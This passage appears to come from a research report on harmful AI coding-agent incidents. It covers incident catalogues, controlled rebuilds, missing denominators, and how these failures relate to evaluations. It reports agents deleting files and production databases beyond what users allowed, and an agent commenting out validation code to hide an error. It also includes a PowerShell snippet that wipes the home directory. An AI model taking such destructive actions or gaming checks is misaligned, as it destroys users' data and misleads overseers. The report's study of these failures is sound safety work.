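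ROGUE-AI includes a scenario involving recursive deletion through links, and GPT-5.6-luna lost files in all 30 repeated sessions. Those repetitions had no control, so they show that the model reliably fails this scenario but not how much of the harm comes from the link. The researchers ran these scenarios in Docker containers, not on users' computers.

### A cleanup script that reaches the home directory

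A script can also delete the wrong folder because a variable does not contain what its author thinks. PowerShell, the standard command shell on Windows, has a built-in variable called `$HOME` for the user's home directory. It ignores the difference between capital and small letters, so `$home` is the same variable. Consider a script that tries to use this name for a temporary folder:

```powershell
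$home = "C:\Temp\shop-test"
Remove-Item -Recurse -Force $home
```

PowerShell rejects the first line with an error because the built-in variable is read-only. It then continues by default, like the shell in the `build_cache` example, and the second line deletes the contents of the real home directory, including the user's documents, keys and settings.

A different variable name would prevent the collision. Setting `$ErrorActionPreference = "Stop"` at the top would end the script at the first error. More generally, the script could resolve the full path before any deletion and stop unless that path is inside the folder meant for cleaning. This check would also catch the junction if the script resolves the junction's target.

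Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident with a cleanup script that reaches the home directory, but their paper doesn't print the script. GPT-5.6-luna caused the file loss in all 30 repeated sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions, where the researchers had removed the hazard. This is the clearest experimental result among the file cases. As with the other file cases, the paper doesn't record how much the original user recovered.

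### Missing denominators

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, and the catalogues give no way to estimate that number. ROGUE-AI's 32 cases of data loss would mean one loss per thousand runs if agents had done 32,000 runs, and one per billion if they had done 32 billion. Laboratory rates of unrequested deletion are based on a known number of runs, but they come from tasks that researchers designed.

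The number of eligible incidents in ROGUE-AI grew from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, and the number without an attacker grew from 13 to 77. This increase may mean that agents became more dangerous, but far more people were also using them, and journalists had learned to look for such stories.

The catalogues probably overstate the share of dramatic deletions and understate the share of wrong values. A dramatic deletion with a written apology attracts attention, whereas a company that quietly restores a table from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Silent errors, such as wrong values, are the least likely to be reported because someone has to discover them first.

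The catalogues are also not independent. Kumar et al. and Wang et al. both include the Replit deletion, and both draw on public incident databases and press reports. Their agreement that many failures involved no attacker therefore partly reflects their shared sources.

The cause of an incident can remain in dispute even when the event is well documented. ROGUE-AI includes an outage at Amazon's cloud service that press reports blamed on an AI coding tool, which they said chose to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can delete an environment only if the access controls allow it.

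### Evidence from rebuilding the incidents

Rebuilding incidents under controlled conditions can partly make up for unreliable reports. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the controls. This difference is strong evidence that the hazards matter. The rates don't measure how often harm occurs in everyday use, because a normal session may not contain a hazard.

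Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 rebuilds. It occurred in 57 rebuilds (53%) with the five current models, and in another 39 only after the researchers switched to other models (mostly older or weaker ones), allowed more steps, or restored details of the product. The 89% figure shows that most of the reported failures are possible, but the 53% figure is more relevant to current models.

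The rebuilds also suggest that the agents failed partly because they did not recognize the hazard. In some scenarios that had often gone wrong, the researchers added a note after every command's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example, that running the tests would drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%. When the note was the same length but about something else, the models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the user's rule lowered the rate only to between 67% and 80%.

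The agents mostly lacked the relevant fact when they needed it. This is consistent with the Replit case, where a stern instruction did not help, and it supports using checks that do not depend on the agent's understanding. A real tool can print such a warning only if somebody has already recognised the danger, and then it is usually better to remove the danger.

### Whether the faults had passed an evaluation

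These reports mostly describe what agents did while they worked, so they are evidence that agents cause side effects outside the patch. They are much weaker evidence that the patches themselves contain latent faults, such as the double refund after a crash. None describes a patch that passed a benchmark's tests and later damaged data, and none gives the agent's benchmark result on a comparable task.

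The PocketOS case has the closest link to an evaluation. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the deletion should not have been possible and said, "We have evals for this." Cooper did not say which tests he meant. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which stages destructive changes for the user to review. But Cursor's agent deleted the database, by calling the programming interface directly. If Cooper meant the tests of Railway's agent, they covered a different route to the database and may well have passed.

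Other cases involve ordinary checks on the agent's work. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that dealt with a type error by commenting out the faulty validation code, which hid the error without fixing it. In the rebuilt Replit case, the check itself causes the damage. In the rebuilt iCloud case, Wang and colleagues mention an empty placeholder file that has the right checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents), so it passes the user's check.

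More complete reports could close part of this gap. According to Wang and colleagues, most leave out the model's version, its instructions, the earlier conversation or the output just before the harmful command. With those details, a developer could recreate the situation with the same model and look up how it had scored on tests of that kind of work.
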